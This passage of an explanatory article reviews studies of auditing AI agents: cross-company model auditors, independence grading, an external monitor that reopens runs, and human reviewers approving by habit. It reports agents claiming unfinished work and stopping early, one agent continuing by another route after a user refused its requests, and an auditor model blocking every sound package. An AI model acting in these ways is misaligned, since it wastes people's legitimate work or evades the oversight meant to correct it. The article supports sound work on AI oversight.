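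Some checks should be done by a script because models do them badly. In *CrossAudit*, Dong and Chen (2026) told a model auditor to convert units before reporting that two numbers disagreed. On five sound pieces of work, it quoted the right conversion factor but multiplied incorrectly, with errors up to 20 times as large as the difference it was supposed to judge. It declared two of the five contradictory. A four-line script makes the same comparison correctly every time.

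Scripts can also be too strict. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that people who wrote checks documented how the checks were lenient but overlooked how they were strict.

### An auditor from another company

CrossAudit pairs a worker model with an auditor model from a different company to stop a model from approving its own mistakes. The two store their records separately, and neither can write to the other's. The auditor receives the submitted files but not the worker's prompts or reasoning.

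A person writes the rulebook, and the auditor can block work only by citing a rule. The rules treat missing evidence as a finding, not as an implicit pass. An audit report that cites no rules is invalid and goes to a person. So does any disagreement that remains after three rounds of revision. The next increment can't go ahead without a valid audit of the exact version submitted.

Dong ran a variant of this loop on a chemistry project, in which a Claude-based agent did the work and OpenAI's Codex audited it. The first seven audits produced 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 findings. The early audits covered a backlog of older work, which partly explains the decline. After that, the rate settled at about one to three findings per cycle.

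Twenty-one audits had produced 23 distinct findings by early August 2026, and later audits confirmed that 20 of these had been fixed. The median audit took six minutes and the longest took 18. Dong and Chen did not record how much human attention the repairs needed.

A steady rate of findings is more informative than an unbroken run of approvals or objections, but it doesn't show what the auditor missed. No second copy of the project ran without audits for comparison, and the same loop that raised the findings also confirmed the repairs. The record also can't show that using an auditor from another company made a difference. A single rule accounted for 25 of the auditor's 39 findings, counting repeats. If a script can test that rule, it would be a cheaper improvement and make much of the model's work unnecessary.

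Dong and Chen also planted 43 defects in 20 of 30 small research packages.

| Auditor | Planted defects found | Sound packages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 17 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude | 38 of 43 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 of 43 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 packages, so its verdicts could not be used to tell which ones were faulty. Its 41 catches also overstate its ability to find defects. It made so many findings that when the researchers shuffled the defects among the packages, its reports still matched about 32 of the 43 on average, compared with about 22 for Claude.

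The researchers trace many of the false stops to a rule that every number must have a unit and a source. Some numbers in the sound packages had units but no sources. GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally, while Claude raised no objection. If a loop had required GPT-5.1's approval, every sound package would have gone to a person. The researchers have since decided to narrow the rule.

The trial does not test whether an auditor from another company is better. A script had generated all the packages, so neither model was checking its own family's work, and each auditor ran only once. The list of planted defects was also public by mistake, which the researchers learned when another company's model audited their project. A later audit found that the loop never ran its code for verifying approvals and that one check could never trigger. Dong and Chen have fixed these faults, but they show that safeguards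 need testing like any other part of the loop.

Using another company also has a price that doesn't appear in these figures, since it means sending that company unpublished work.

### Grading how independent an auditor is

An auditor can be independent in one respect and not in another. For example, an outside firm may use the same model as the worker, or read logs that the worker's operator can edit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading each audit from 0 to 3 in three respects.

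| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does it run on? | Who could have altered the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The worker or its operators | The same model family and tools | The worker itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | A different version, with some shared tools | The operator or model provider |
| 2 | An outside firm that the organisation pays | Another company's model and tools | Nobody, once the record exists |
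| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays | No shared learned component | Nobody, even while the record is being made |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one weak point can be enough to let a fault through. Suppose an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to recheck invoices, relying on the provider's logs. The audit's three grades are 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0, the same as when an agent certifies its own work.

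Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what share of faults such an audit might find. They assume that the second agent catches 9.9% of the faults the first one misses, and that the team reports 60% of what it catches. For two of the four kinds of fault they consider, the result is 0.099 × 0.6, or 5.9%. For the other two, altered logs and secret coordination between agents, the result is zero because these faults would not appear in the provider's logs.

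These numbers are modelled estimates, not measurements, and other plausible assumptions put the 5.9% anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The comparisons are therefore more useful than the percentages. An outside firm that uses the worker's AI model family is estimated to find 8.9% of the faults in its worst category. An internal team with a different AI model, scripted checks and tamper-proof records is estimated to find 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption. An operator with a limited budget might do better to change the auditor's AI model and evidence before hiring an outside firm.

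An audit with a grade of 0 can still be useful, because the grade measures independence and a capable auditor can be right without being independent. QED's proof checker was an example. The calculation also leaves out false stops, so an auditor that objected to everything would do very well in it.

A high grade also doesn't show that the evidence is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 public addresses in which a program may have read 82 only in part. For 74 of these, it stopped at exactly its size limit. Even if nobody has tampered with such a record, it can mislead an auditor who takes it for the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend noting in every record whether the reading finished, what it was meant to cover and what it left out.

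### A separate process that can reopen a finished run

An agent that treats its task as finished won't look for further problems. The monitor in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* runs outside the agent, so it can still act after the agent has stopped. It calls its model judge only once the result files are complete. The run ends only when the monitor records it as finished, even if the agent has already submitted its final report.

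In the clearest case, an agent was improving a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. It had two serious candidates:

| Candidate | Overall score | Change in the score for northern forests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The difference in overall score was small enough to be noise. An auditor that used only this score would have chosen the aggressive candidate, which did serious damage in the forests. The overall score was outside evidence, but because it was an average, improvements elsewhere hid the damage.

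The judge and the agent ran on the same model, so a difference in models can't explain the advantage here. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the outside process from that of the regional scores. The agent's instructions already required regional checks, yet it still damaged the northern forests in a run without the monitor. But the evidence for the monitor's decision comes from a single run.

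The monitor also prevented two early stops. In one case, the agent searched further but kept the original model. That may have been the right choice, but the extra search did not produce a better model. When a monitor of this kind wrongly intervenes, it causes unnecessary work, and the researchers did not measure how much.

### What happens when the auditor can't decide?

If a loop halts whenever an audit breaks down, even rare breakdowns can stop most long runs. Suppose each attempt at an audit has an independent 3% chance of getting no answer. A run of 50 cycles would then have a 78% chance of halting at least once. If the loop repeats a failed audit once before halting, the chance falls to about 4%. Repeating the audit won't help during a long outage or when a file is missing.

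Halting is also the wrong response when the auditor has found a fault. The auditor had found the 84 planted faults that Bhardwaj and colleagues' checks wrongly recorded as "not judged". Halting kept the faulty work from getting through, but it also took away the worker's chance to fix it.

The other option is to escalate to a person. This saves human attention only if few cases are escalated, and an auditor like GPT-5.1 in the packages trial would escalate them all. Escalation also weakens the guarantee of the both-must-pass rule, because the person can overrule a stop. If every stop goes to a person who lets a share *h* of the faulty cases continue, the earlier formula for ignored verdicts applies, with *h* in place of *e*. If the auditor misses 10% of faults and a careful person lets through 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 19%. If habit raises *h* to 50%, the miss rate is 55%.

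*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports that some agent frameworks let actions in a parallel branch take effect while a run is paused for human approval, so a later rejection can't prevent them.

### When people begin to approve by habit

The best evidence that people become more lenient comes from reviews of code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such contributions to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of contributions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. With the reviews ordered by experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

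In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. But the agents may have improved, which would explain both the higher approval rate for their code and the fewer comments on it. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, but acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time. Without one, the study can't show how many of the approvals were false.

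Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. The post treats this as a sign that manual review can become habitual, and uses it to support a change that reduces the number of requests. But most requests are probably harmless, so a careful person might also approve 97% of them.

Other evidence suggests that too many requests wear people down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the action would do to the user's files. For instance, a request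 to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it can run anything the script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may also approve because they need to get on with their work. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. In a discussion cited by *Loop Engineering* (2026), developers warn that agents working overnight can produce more code than a team can review. The human check then becomes a "rubber stamp" while the system still reports that all is well.

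Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine long runs of approvals, but they did not test either idea. An operator could also measure *h* directly by planting known faults among the cases that go to people, as one would for a model auditor, though reviewers would then have more cases to check.

### Which failures does each safeguard reach?

The table includes three safeguards from earlier sections: sealed acceptance tests, limits on what the judge reads, and outside measurements. "None" means that no safeguard discussed in this section addresses the failure.

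| Failure | Safeguard that reaches it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The material to be checked is missing | Treating missing evidence as a finding | Files that exist but have no real content |
| The worker claims work it did not do | Requiring evidence | False figures that the worker's own code recorded |
| An old result no longer applies | Tying evidence to the current version | Records that cover only part of the work |
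| The worker's account sways the auditor | A script, or limits on what the judge reads | Questions that need both judgement and the worker's account |
| The worker writes tests that are too easy | A sealed acceptance test | Faults that the sealed test doesn't cover |
| Worker and auditor make the same mistake | A script and another company's model | Mistakes common to models from different companies |
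| The files can't show whether the work succeeded | An outside measurement | Anything the measurement leaves out |
| An average hides local damage | A separate process that checks each part | Parts that nobody measures |
| The audit breaks down | Allowing no work to continue without a valid audit | Halts whenever the auditor is unavailable |
| The program ignores the verdict | An enforced gate | Actions that take effect during a pause |
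| Each change is small, but they add up | None; this needs a fixed reference | Slow drift |
| The goal or the rulebook is wrong | None | Work that meets the wrong standard |
| The data were wrong before the loop received them | None | For example, readings from a faulty instrument |
| People approve by habit | None with test results | Faults that the auditor caught and a person let through |
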